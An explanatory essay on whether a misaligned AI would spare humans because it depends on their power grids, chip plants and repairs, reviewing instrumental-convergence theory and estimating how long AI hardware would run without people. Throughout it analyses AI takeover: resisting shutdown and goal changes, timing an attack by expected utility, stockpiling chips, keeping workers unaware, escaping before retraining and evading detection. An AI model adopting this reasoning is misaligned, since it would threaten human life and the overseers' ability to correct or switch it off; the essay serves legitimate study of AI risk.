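# Instrumental restraint in capable AI systems and the assumption of rational goal-pursuit

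## The argument that an AI would spare what it depends on

Instrumental restraint means holding back from a harmful action because it would damage one's own prospects, regardless of how one feels about the people it would hurt. The idea supports the hope that a capable AI that calculated well would leave people and the industries they run alone. AI systems depend on people for electricity, computer chips and repairs, so an AI that attacked either would cut off its own support.

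The argument concerns misaligned AI, meaning an AI whose goals or behaviour differ from what its developers and users intend. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, uses "misaligned" for a machine intelligence with goals other than the ones people wish it had. A misaligned system need not be malicious. One that pursues high test scores when its developers wanted working software is misaligned, and in most settings it does little damage. The worry is about misaligned systems capable enough to seize or wreck things that people need. The usual arguments that such a system would seize power and that it would hold back both assume a far-sighted agent that calculates well. Much of the reassurance depends on whether real systems fit that description.

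### From Butler to the present

The English writer Samuel Butler made an early version of this argument in "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter published under the name "Cellarius" in *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life that was overtaking humanity. He expected them to domesticate people rather than kill them, writing that they would "treat us kindly" because they needed people in order to exist, much as people need the lower animals. He thought machines would need people to feed them, mend them and help them reproduce.

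In the same letter, Butler wrote that this dependence would last only until machines had reproductive organs of their own. He thought this was remote but possible, since people had every interest in building such organs. He closed by calling for the destruction of every machine. He later reworked the passage for his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where he introduced the hope of kindly machines with the words "Herein lies our danger" and attributed it to people too ready to accept their own subjection.

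Modern versions of the argument rely on supply chains rather than Butler's comparison with livestock. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), compare people's importance to AI with that of oxygen-producing plants to people. They argue that a superintelligence, by which they mean an AI generally better than humans at almost any cognitive task, would presumably recognise this and try to preserve humanity. Much as Butler did, they add that such an AI might decide people were superfluous if mining, shipping, power-plant construction and chipmaking all ran without them. The economist Noah Smith similarly writes in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026) that AI will need humans as its agents in the physical world "for years to come", and could safely dispense with them only once it controlled mining, chip fabrication and robot manufacturing.

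Jeffrey Heninger works through the objections in more detail in an essay for the research group AI Impacts. He starts with a scenario from *AGI Ruin* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, in which everyone on Earth drops dead within the same second. Heninger replies that making the other side lose is not the same as winning. He writes, "Murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI" (transformative AI). Power stations need people to run them and replace broken parts. GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, last about five to seven years by his figures, and each step in making them depends on a few key firms in different parts of the world. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the minds of engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship, so an AI that killed them would lose that knowledge.

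### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. The AI needs infrastructure that people run.
2. The AI knows this.
3. Disruption, meaning action that damages or seizes systems people rely on, would destroy what the AI needs.
4. The AI has long-term goals, and must survive to achieve them.
5. The AI acts on its best estimate of what serves those goals.

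Therefore the AI refrains from disruption.

AI's need for human-run infrastructure depends on the state of the economy and can end. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss when AI might become self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems would have the factories, mines and robots to maintain and expand themselves without human labour. Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks self-sufficiency looks like a requirement for AI to drive humanity fully extinct. She and Lee, a journalist, differ by decades on when to expect self-sufficiency.

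Dependence also gives an AI a motive to become independent. *The AI apocalypse myth*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, describes the extermination of humanity as "mass suicide" for AIs. One reader replied that a system's current means of support may not be the only possible one. Another pointed out that Uber needed human drivers to make money but still tried to develop driverless cars. An AI could therefore depend on humans and still work steadily to end that dependence.

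One version of the argument would apply even under full automation. Techno-Science's *Is AI dependent on humanity for its survival?* presents humanity as life insurance for machines. A severe solar storm, like the one that disrupted telegraph networks in 1859, could disable power grids and computers together while leaving people unharmed and able to rebuild. The article cites a 2017 estimate of 3% to 10.3% for such a storm in any ten years, and puts the chance over several centuries close to 100%. Over three hundred years, the upper estimate gives about 96%, but the lower gives only about 60%. Whatever the odds, this is a weak reason to spare humanity, because an AI could store shielded spare equipment instead, and survivors of a hostile machine civilisation might well refuse to switch it back on.

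### Goals, expected utility and bounded rationality

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. For an AI with the final goal of proving theorems, survival is an instrumental goal, because the AI can't prove theorems once it has stopped running. The same reasoning seems to apply to many other final goals. This is the basis of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. Here, an AI "wants" an outcome if its behaviour reliably steers towards it, whether or not the AI has feelings.

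Decision theorists compare risky options by expected utility. For each option, they multiply the value an agent places on each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. An expected-utility maximiser values outcomes on one fixed scale and picks the option with the highest total.

Suppose the theorem-proving AI values a future in which it controls all the world's computers at 100, a future under its present human supervision at 60, and a future in which it stops running at 0. It could kill everyone now, and it estimates a 40% chance that it could then keep its own supply chain running. The attack has an expected utility of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40. Restraint guarantees 60, so the AI holds back. If its estimate rises to 70%, the attack's expected utility becomes 70 and the AI attacks. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning does not depend on them. The AI places no value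 on people in either case, and its decision changes only because its estimate of its own abilities does.

An AI's estimate of its chance of surviving without people can be wrong. Every physical agent has bounded rationality, meaning that it makes decisions with limited time, information and computing power, so it works from partial evidence, uses approximations and stops deliberating at some point. Suppose the true chance of survival is 40%, but the AI, which has never run a chip factory, believes it is 70% and attacks. It then has a 60% chance of perishing along with its victims. The AI's dependence on people protects them only through its beliefs about that dependence. The AI could also underestimate its chance of survival and hold back for longer than its situation required.

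### What happens without long-term goals

Heninger argues that the AI in the scenario he is criticising would care about dooming itself, because it is assumed to have long-term goals and needs to survive to keep pursuing them. He does not find it obvious that a transformative AI would have such goals. If it did not, his argument would lose its relevance, but so would much of the case for expecting the AI to kill everyone, because an agent that does not care about the distant future has less reason to gather resources and power.

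This is the most useful point in the essay because it means neither side can use the premise selectively. Someone who dismisses takeover because AI systems lack far-reaching ambitions cannot then rely on those ambitions to keep the systems careful. An AI concerned only with finishing today's task has little reason to care whether it owns the world's chip factories in ten years or whether they have closed. But the motives to seize resources and to preserve them need not weaken at the same rate. Damaging a power grid might help with today's task, and an AI with no interest in next year would not hold back to protect its future supplies.

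Dependence might also affect systems that do not plan. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask what natural selection would favour among AI lineages, families of systems that share the same trained model and infrastructure, without assuming that the systems calculate. In their model, some instances spend resources on helping people, while others spend everything on copying themselves. Help that only makes the human population healthier gives a lineage no advantage over its rivals, since they all share the benefit. Helping does give a lineage an advantage after a fault in shared infrastructure, which can strike the whole lineage at once, if people prefer to restore the systems that have helped them.

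The hedge works only if people can tell helpful systems from the rest accurately enough and the lineages have limited ability to restore themselves. If either condition fails, selection favours no helpfulness. Lo and Zhao call this "a more conditional answer to Butler's conjecture". But one of their results resembles Heninger's conclusion. Under their assumptions, AI lineages that cannot restore themselves never drive the human population to zero, even where they help too little for it to grow. This result comes from a mathematical model and does not estimate how existing AI companies or their customers would behave.

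### Secret testing, willing workers and murder-suicide

Heninger grants that a sufficiently capable AI might work out how to run the supply chain by itself. But the AI would have to try the work to be confident that it could do it, and until then it would be staking its future on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as human ones would reduce this risk but not remove it, since most people have good hands and still find particular trades hard to learn.

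Heninger thinks people would catch an AI practising in secret far more easily than they would catch it lying about its intentions, because semiconductor manufacture and a private electricity grid are hard to hide. This is a good argument against a secret plot, but it assumes that the AI needs to hide the practice. In conversation with Lee, Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on the unwritten knowledge of chip workers because automating that work is profitable. Lee doubts that the gains would be so large. If Cotra is right, the tests that Heninger regards as a warning sign would take place openly, at the request of the AI's owners.

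The AI could also keep the skilled workers alive and obedient, by force or persuasion, until it has learned their jobs. Heninger answers that the AI would then have to win over every relevant person, across many countries and perhaps ideologies, which is much harder than persuading a small group of its choosing. But the workers need not know that they are serving an AI. In a Live Science extract from Gregory Stock's 2026 book, an imagined AI prefers to let people believe that building more power stations, memory and advanced chips was their own idea. Such an AI would spare the people it depends on, as the argument predicts, but humanity would still have lost control of its future. A commenter on *The AI apocalypse myth* made the related point that humanity's survival as slaves or livestock would also be a catastrophe. The argument implies only that an AI would spare the workers it needs until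 it can replace them.

The remaining case is an agent that does not mind dying. Heninger concedes that murder-suicide exists among humans, and he classes an AI that kills everyone before securing its supplies as a potential case of it, rather than as an AI pursuing long-term power in the usual way. He thinks this danger deserves attention but feels less pressing than that of intelligent beings who kill to increase their power. However, such an attack would be rational if the AI's final goal were a single event that the attack itself brought about, because surviving afterwards would have no value to it.

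One reader of the essay accepted that an AI would need people for at least some time, but complained that Heninger had not tried to solve this problem from the AI's side. The reader thought that anyone who tried would find obvious partial remedies. For example, a stockpile of spare chips or a private field of solar panels would not make the AI independent, but either would raise its estimated chance of surviving an attack, and in the numerical example above that estimate determines whether the AI attacks.

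### Three kinds of disruption

Whether disruption would destroy what the AI needs depends on what the AI disrupts. The argument applies directly when the target is the AI's own supply, such as the power stations, chip factories and repair crews that its data centres depend on. It is strongest when everything is disrupted at once, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, because that removes both the supply and everyone who could restore it.

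An AI's dependence on electricity and hardware gives it less reason to spare systems that only people need. Smith, in Noahpinion, describes a future in which AI has written the software for nearly all agricultural machinery in the developed world. A malicious update could then stop the tractors, harvesters and food-processing plants, and people would begin to starve within weeks. An attack on that scale would also harm the AI indirectly, because power-station crews would starve with everyone else, and a far-sighted AI would take that into account. But an AI could carry out smaller attacks, such as disabling a hospital network, emptying a pension fund or causing a food shortage in a region without chip factories, and still receive electricity and hardware.

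Other things may prevent such attacks. Smith expects no single company to monopolise AI, so people could probably use another system to repair the farm software. An AI might also hold back for fear that people would trace the damage and switch it off. That fear depends on people's ability to detect and punish an attack, so it disappears wherever the AI expects to escape notice, even if the AI still relies on people for all its chips and electricity.

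## Why different goals are said to lead to the same means

According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, almost any final goal gives an agent a reason to want to keep running. To avoid being switched off, one AI might behave well and another might attack people. The thesis is the main support for the prediction that a capable AI would try to seize power. The argument for restraint also relies on the thesis, since one of the argument's premises is that an AI must survive to achieve its goals.

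### From a chess robot to a general thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm. His opening example is a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, would resist any attempt to turn it off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. The robot would not need malice to do this, because it can't win games while it is off and more computers would let it examine more moves.

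He called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced AI "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves designers room to remove them. Besides protecting oneself and acquiring resources, his list includes improving oneself, as well as clarifying one's goals and expressing them as a utility function, the fixed scale of value that an expected-utility maximiser uses.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into a general thesis in 2012. He wrote that certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations" (quoted in Thorstad 2026, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*), and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He listed survival, goal preservation, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

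The other four means, like survival, would help the theorem-proving AI from the earlier example. If engineers rewrote it to compose music, it would prove fewer theorems, so the rewrite would set back its present goal. Better reasoning, faster chips and more electricity would each help it prove more.

Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any intelligence could have any final goal, such as making paperclips or calculating the digits of π. If both theses are true, a very intelligent AI may not share people's concerns but will probably want resources they need. Bostrom saw in this the outline of an argument that machine superintelligence would lead to existential catastrophe by default. He hedged the claim heavily, which Gallow acknowledges in *Instrumental Divergence* before arguing against it.

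### How Carlsmith's argument uses the thesis

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made convergence part of a longer argument that AI poses an existential risk. As Thorstad presents it, the argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act towards goals.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
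3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The fourth premise relies on convergence directly, because it assumes power would be useful to systems with many different goals. The third also relies on it, though less obviously. If nearly every useful goal makes power worth having, developers will struggle to find a goal that is both useful and safe.

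Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that if agents tend to seek power by default, the burden of proof is on developers, who have to be confident before deployment that training has removed the tendency. The argument holds if they lack that confidence, even without proof that every AI will seek power.

### Three end states against one

Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), looked for a mathematical basis for the thesis. In a small decision tree that illustrates the main idea, an agent chooses between two doors. The left door leads to a passage with one end state, A, and the right door leads to a junction with three end states, B, C and D. Both routes take the same number of steps, the agent stays permanently in the end state it reaches, and only that state carries reward.

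If the four rewards are drawn at random, independently and by the same method, with no ties, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. An optimal agent, which always finds and follows the best available plan, goes left only if A has the highest reward, so it goes right three times in four. With 99 end states behind the right door, it would go right 99 times in 100.

The result holds even if the rewards are not drawn independently. Any four different rewards can be distributed among the end states in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the highest reward behind the right door. Turner and colleagues use this kind of count to give "most goals" a precise meaning. Their theorem compares two actions that lead to separate regions, each of which the agent can reach only by taking that action. If the options in one region include a relabelled copy of the options in the other, then at least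 as many ways of distributing the rewards favour the larger region as favour the smaller. This holds for every discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an agent values the next period relative to this one.

They also define power as a quantity. The power of a position s is

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

where γ is the discount factor, V is the value of the best plan available from s, R is the reward for already being at s, and E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R leaves only the future, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite. In the tree, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the passage to A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

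This applies to AI safety when A represents shutdown. An agent that is switched off stays off, so models often represent shutdown as a single state that leads only to itself. Avoiding shutdown is then optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents with a discount factor near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

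The three-in-four figure holds only if the agent plans perfectly, rewards attach to states, and nothing is known about which state carries which reward. It is not the probability that a real system will resist shutdown. If an engineer reliably gave A the highest reward, the agent would go left every time.

### Whether counting goals predicts behaviour

Thorstad objects to the counting itself. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has ten end states and the junction has three, then by the same count the agent goes to Dreamland in ten cases out of thirteen. So either designers can make an AI safe by adding pointless states to its options, or a sensible agent would value all ten states alike because they are so similar. Thorstad sympathises with the second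 answer, but accepting it means giving up the assumption that made shutdown look unattractive, which is that the number of states matters.

A defender of convergence can accept this and argue without counting states. Tarsney repeats Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot counting sheep in Dreamland doesn't fetch the coffee either. This argument starts from a particular goal and a fact about how an agent achieves it, so it doesn't depend on how many states anyone assigns to shutdown. It works for most jobs that people would give a machine, but someone has to make it separately for each goal, and it yields no general probability.

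Thorstad also objects that we learn little about an actual agent by redistributing its rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those values were swapped, he would rob her, but nothing in his upbringing brought him close to that. Adding blackmail and murder to his options multiplies the redistributions under which he commits a crime, but doesn't make him more dangerous. Similarly, a trained AI's values depend on its training, which Turner's model leaves out.

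This seems right, and it means the theorem applies only to agents whose goals we know nothing about. It does not show that trained systems are safer than systems with random goals. Rewarding an agent for finishing long jobs despite obstacles might be more likely than a random draw to produce goals that favour staying switched on. Finding out would require experiments on actual models.

Thorstad also notes that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. An agent can resist shutdown without wanting to rule anyone. In Carlsmith's argument, resistance to shutdown mainly explains why people could not stop an AI that was already seizing power, and it does not explain why the AI would start.

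### From useful to pursued

These objections rest on a distinction that would matter even if the theorem had no flaws. Thorstad splits Bostrom's thesis into the claim that certain means would help agents achieve a wide range of goals and the claim that a wide range of agents will probably pursue those means. Thorstad could use more money for many of his purposes, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

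Gallow reaches the same distinction by considering what pursuing a useful thing would involve. A billion dollars would help him with most of his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take time that he values more and would probably fail. Whether an agent should pursue something depends on how useful it would be, what the agent would have to give up, the chance of success and the alternatives.

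An obvious objection is that both examples assume human values. An AI with an arbitrary goal need not care about bank customers, and a superintelligence might be able to gain power with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that the drawbacks are small means assuming something about the AI's desires. If we can't infer an AI's desires from its intelligence, we aren't entitled to that assumption.

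This answer is only partly convincing. Many drawbacks do depend on an agent's desires, but a high chance of destruction is a drawback for nearly any agent with unfinished work, and greater ability can lower that chance. So the more capable an agent is relative to its opponents, the easier it is to infer that it will pursue a means that is useful to it, though this never follows automatically.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises a related difficulty about the word "useful". Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it is to promote a goal. One possible account is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to come about, but this depends on what the action is compared with. Buying a spare generator improves a data centre's chance of keeping power compared with having no generator, but might lower it compared with spending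 the money on a second grid connection.

Thorstad thinks the argument for existential risk needs an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Ordinary misalignment does not establish this, since an AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it would disempower humanity to get it.

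The standard evidence for such extreme goals comes from training failures. One agent earned reward for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he calls far from the best, to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

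The exchange is good evidence that a language model can recognise a monstrous plan, but much weaker evidence about what an agent does when it has tools, a deadline and a less obvious way to cause harm. Thorstad and Tarsney also apply different standards. Thorstad asks for a strong argument that catastrophic power-seeking is likely, in keeping with the policy attention it receives. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, so someone could accept all of Thorstad's objections to the proofs and still want precautions.

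### What random desires favour

Gallow grants the orthogonality thesis and imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are drawn at random. Every possible world has the same expected value for her, values above and below that average are equally likely, and how much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes another. He then asks which choices such desires would make rational.

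In a single decision between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the options are. If she must either keep calculating π or seize a data centre, and no later decisions follow, the odds are even. Gallow finds three biases, which appear only when she has more than two options or faces later decisions.

Sia leans towards options that leave less to chance, at least if her desires follow a normal distribution. An option with one certain result might be worth a great deal to her or very little. The value of an option that could lead to many different worlds is an average of their values, so it is seldom the best or worst. In Gallow's illustration with three options, she chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. The effect is modest, and he sees no reason to think that gathering resources or improving oneself generally leaves less to chance. Self-improvement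 may well leave more, because Sia can't be sure what she will choose afterwards.

She also leans towards choices that leave her more choices later. Suppose, in a variant of Turner's tree, she can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when she takes one. If there are four prizes, her desires for them are independent, and she must take the last one if she reaches it, then she waits on the first day three times out of four.

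Gallow then shows that a tendency to favor options that leave more choices for later can conflict with survival. In the example, Sia chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, and she faces the same choice again each time she survives. If the game can last ten rounds, she has eleven possible plans, ten of which begin with roulette. If she is equally likely to adopt any plan, the chance that she plays roulette is ten in eleven.

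The third bias favours keeping her present desires. Suppose changing them would make her choose outcome *a*, while keeping them lets her choose between *a* and *b*. If the values she assigns to the three possible worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, the world in which she changes her desires and gets *a* is the best only one time in three. She therefore keeps her desires two times in three.

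Gallow's conclusion that the convergence thesis is mostly false is too strong. He bases it on the fact that, for most items on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which random desires don't favour them. But Bostrom claimed convergence across a wide range of situations, and exceptions don't refute that claim unless they are common. Gallow himself says he knows no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions an AI might face. The roulette game is also unusual because it rewards risking death with further choices, while outside such games dying usually ends an agent's choices.

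Gallow's results also depend on a less visible assumption, that Sia can care about how she reaches an outcome as well as about the outcome itself. She might then hate a world where she seizes a data centre and leaves it idle, but love one where she never seizes it. This difference is irrelevant to an AI that cares only about the number of theorems proved, and extra computers can only help it. But if training has given an AI a settled dislike of breaking into things, the difference may determine whether it seizes the data centre. The even odds therefore come partly from treating every like or dislike of a method as equally probable.

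### Whether an agent must keep its goals

Gallow calls desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject it. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

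Suppose the theorem-proving AI learns on Monday that it will lose its goal overnight unless it presses a button. It doesn't press the button, and on Tuesday it composes music instead of proving theorems. It isn't neglecting its goal on Tuesday, because proving theorems is no longer its goal.

The trouble with this reasoning is that on Monday the AI still wants theorems and can foresee that leaving the button alone will mean fewer of them. A defender of the timing problem can reply that the shortfall comes only after the goal has gone, but we normally judge a decision by what the agent wanted and expected when making it.

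The disagreement is about which goal the agent uses to judge the future. Suppose the AI expects to prove ten theorems a day for ten days. If it judges the whole period by Monday's goal, pressing the button is worth 100 theorems and letting the goal lapse is worth ten. If it judges each day by the goal it will have on that day, it loses nothing by letting the goal lapse. But such an agent would have an odd incentive to give itself a goal so easy that it always succeeded.

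An expected-utility maximiser judges outcomes on one fixed scale, so it presses the button unless something else outweighs the loss. Tarsney assumes such a scale by making his agents certain that their utilities won't change, so the timing problem doesn't affect the formal results. Southan and colleagues do cast doubt on the idea that rationality alone requires every agent with a goal to defend it. An AI without a fixed scale might let its developers retrain it, and would have one fewer motive for a confrontation, meaning an attempt to end people's power to shut it down or correct it. Whether capable systems must have such a scale is a separate dispute about coherent preferences.

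### When power is a default

Tarsney tries to keep what is true in the thesis by stating exactly when it holds. His agent faces a finite decision tree with a finite set of at least three possible outcomes. It maximises expected utility, picks at random between equally good options, and is certain that it will keep maximising with the same utilities. Its utility function comes from a random draw that meets three conditions.

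- **Symmetry:** swapping the utilities of any outcomes gives an equally probable utility function.
- **Regularity:** the draw gives some probability to every region of possible utility functions, however small, so it rules out no kind of goal in advance.
- **Non-uniformity:** the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero.

On this account, an agent's power is the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Tarsney compares these ranges in four ways and proves a different result for each.

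| How position X gives more power than position Y | Whether a random agent chooses X |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others besides | More likely than not |
| X extends Y's range of lotteries in every direction | With probability 1 |
| X offers a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries, and others besides | At least as likely as not |
| X extends a relabelled copy of Y's range in every direction | More likely than not |

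Survival fits the first row, with some idealisation. An agent that survives can always do nothing, which gives it the same lottery as its destruction would have, and it has other options too. Money, energy and computing power come close to fitting the second row if they help with any goal at all. Tarsney admits that this takes more idealisation, and that real choices rarely fit the first two rows because most actions close off some options.

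He also proves that no complete ranking by power can work. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes and two positions an agent could be in. In the first position, the agent can eliminate one outcome of its choice, which leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that values one outcome at 0 and the other three at 1 gets an expected value of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0 gets 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. We can't say which position a random agent will prefer without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

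These gaps matter less when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every expected-utility maximiser would find that attractive and might accept large risks to get it. Tarsney's two exceptions are agents whose prospects are already very good without seeking power and agents for whom seeking it has very large downsides. He thinks convergence may predict little in a world of many competing powers, where none can hope for near-absolute control.

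This partly answers Thorstad, who wanted to know why an agent would seek power on a catastrophic scale, but power in Tarsney's sense need not come at anyone's expense. If a group of friends will each agree to any pizza that another suggests, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another. Tarsney also doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals. He allows that an agent might be averse to seeking power, and argues that in complete ignorance such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction to it. Developers who train against power-seeking are not in complete ignorance, though they may be wrong about how well the training worked.

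### What follows for restraint

The items on Bostrom's list conflict for an AI that depends on people. People threaten its survival because they can switch it off or retrain it, and Bostrom noted that an AI might regard them as both threats and physical resources. But as long as people staff its supply chain, they are also its suppliers, and preserving suppliers is as much a convergent means as removing threats.

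The argument from open options can therefore favour waiting. Suppose an attack today would leave the AI with one future, in which it runs until its chips wear out. If it waits, it could go on working for people, come to terms with them, or attack later from a stronger position. This is the tree with one end state on one branch and three on the other, where an optimal agent with random rewards waits three times in four. The bias against leaving things to chance that Gallow describes may also favour waiting. He observes that a plan to exterminate humanity could depend heavily on how people responded, which would make its results hard to predict.

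Suppose instead that engineers will replace the AI's goals next month, and that it has its own supply of power and chips that would last for years. Waiting now leads to one future, while attacking or escaping leads to several, so counting futures in the same way favours acting at once. The AI's final goal can be the same in both cases. The cases differ in what people supply, what they threaten and how soon, and those facts also determine how much the AI would gain from attacking or waiting.

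## What AI systems still need from people

AI systems depend on people for electricity, cooling and replacement chips. If people stopped providing these, some of the supplies would fail long before others.

| What AI needs | Who provides it now | How long AI could run if they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Grid controllers, power-station staff, fuel suppliers and line crews | Disputed, with guesses from days to months, and longer for a site with its own solar panels |
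| Cooling | Data-centre technicians | Until equipment breaks, and then not for long |
| Working servers | Data-centre engineers and manufacturers' repair staff | Years, on a shrinking number of chips |
| New chips | Chip-plant workers and the firms that build and service their machines | Years, since existing chips would keep running |
| Minerals and fuel | Miners and refinery workers | Years for chips, much less for power stations that burn fuel |
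| Transport | Drivers, ship crews and dock workers | As long as the fuel and spare parts on site last |

### Power and cooling

Electricity is the most urgent need. Grid controllers have to match supply to demand from moment to moment, power stations need fuel and maintenance, and crews have to repair lines after storms. Data centres have batteries and generators for short outages, but the generators need fuel too.

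No country has tested how long its grid would run without staff, and people who debate AI takeover give very different guesses. Some expect the grid to fail within days or weeks. Others reply that nuclear and hydroelectric stations could run unattended for weeks or months, and solar panels for decades. The longer estimates are for individual power sources, though, and a working station is of little use to a data centre if the line between them is down. A small site with its own panels and batteries seems more likely to keep running for a long time than a very large data centre.

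An AI could take over much of the control work, which people already do through computers, but repairs require a physical body. At a Beijing conference in August 2026, a humanoid robot called Tien Kung 3.0 checked high-voltage cabinets for faults, according to Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). Its maker told the Chinese state newspaper that similar robots were already working in several provinces. Even if they were, finding a fault in a cabinet is much easier than climbing a pole to replace a cable.

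Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Fans, pumps and chillers carry the heat away and can run unattended until something breaks or leaks. Chips slow down or switch off when they overheat, so a cooling failure can stop a site that still has power. Poor cooling also seems to shorten a chip's life. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, describes Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Cold air entered at the bottom of each stack of processors, and those near the bottom outlasted those near the top.

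### How long the chips would last

Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* helped spread the claim that heavily used AI chips last only one to three years. Goedecke traces the claim to an anonymous investor's post quoting an unnamed Google architect, probably from a paid interview. The same article contains better evidence from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, which faults in the chips or their memory interrupted 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would fail each year. If the rate stayed constant and nobody replaced any, half would still be working after about seven years.

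Titan's chips lasted longer where cooling was good. In the bottom section of each stack, more than 95% survived for three years. After six years, over 90% of those nearest the cold air were still working, and over 60% of those furthest from it. Google claims to have eight-year-old chips of its own design running at full load. But newer chips draw more power and may wear out faster.

IBM's experience suggests a shorter hardware life. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites the company's reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, with many faults needing the manufacturer's repair staff. If every failure were permanent, half the hardware would be gone after about three years at the lower rate and just over one year at the higher. The real loss would be slower, because a restart or a spare part fixes some faults. Heninger's figure of five to seven years for a chip's life therefore looks reasonable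 if it is read as the time by which perhaps half the chips fail, rather than all of them.

Companies often replace chips long before they break. An Nvidia H100 might earn $36,000 in its second year and lose money by its fourth, according to figures in Fortune (2026), because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. An AI with no competitors or shareholders could run its old chips until they failed.

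Chips can also stop working without wearing out. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 855 days of records from Delta, an Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 AI chips. Its servers were available 99.5% of the time, which means about seven minutes of downtime a day. Many faults needed only a reset or a restart, which an AI could order through software. The AI would have to monitor for faults, since one memory fault during testing lasted 17 days because there was no monitoring to prompt a reset. Engineers also replaced chips that failed repeatedly, which has to be done by hand.

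The whole of Delta went down eight times in that period. Two outages were for maintenance, and the other six came from network faults, file-system errors and a tornado that disturbed the power supply. None came from a faulty chip. A system like this would shut down unexpectedly roughly every five months, so without engineers it could stop for good while nearly all its chips still worked.

Training a new model is more fragile than running a finished one, because it needs far more chips working together and a single failure can halt the entire run. *MCCL* (2026) repeats an estimate that if each network link lasted five years on average, a training run on 100,000 chips would have its first failure within half an hour. Five years is about 43,800 hours, which divided by 100,000 is about 26 minutes. An AI without engineers would therefore probably lose the ability to train large successors before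 it lost the ability to run.

### Chip plants, mines and transport

If every chip plant closed tomorrow, the chips already in use would keep running. But no replacements would be made, so the number of working chips would fall at roughly the rates above.

Restarting the chip plants would be very hard. Production begins with high-purity quartz from specialised mines. Factories turn it into silicon wafers, and other factories etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, which print patterns with light. In his debate with Cotra, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know details such as the settings a particular machine needs.

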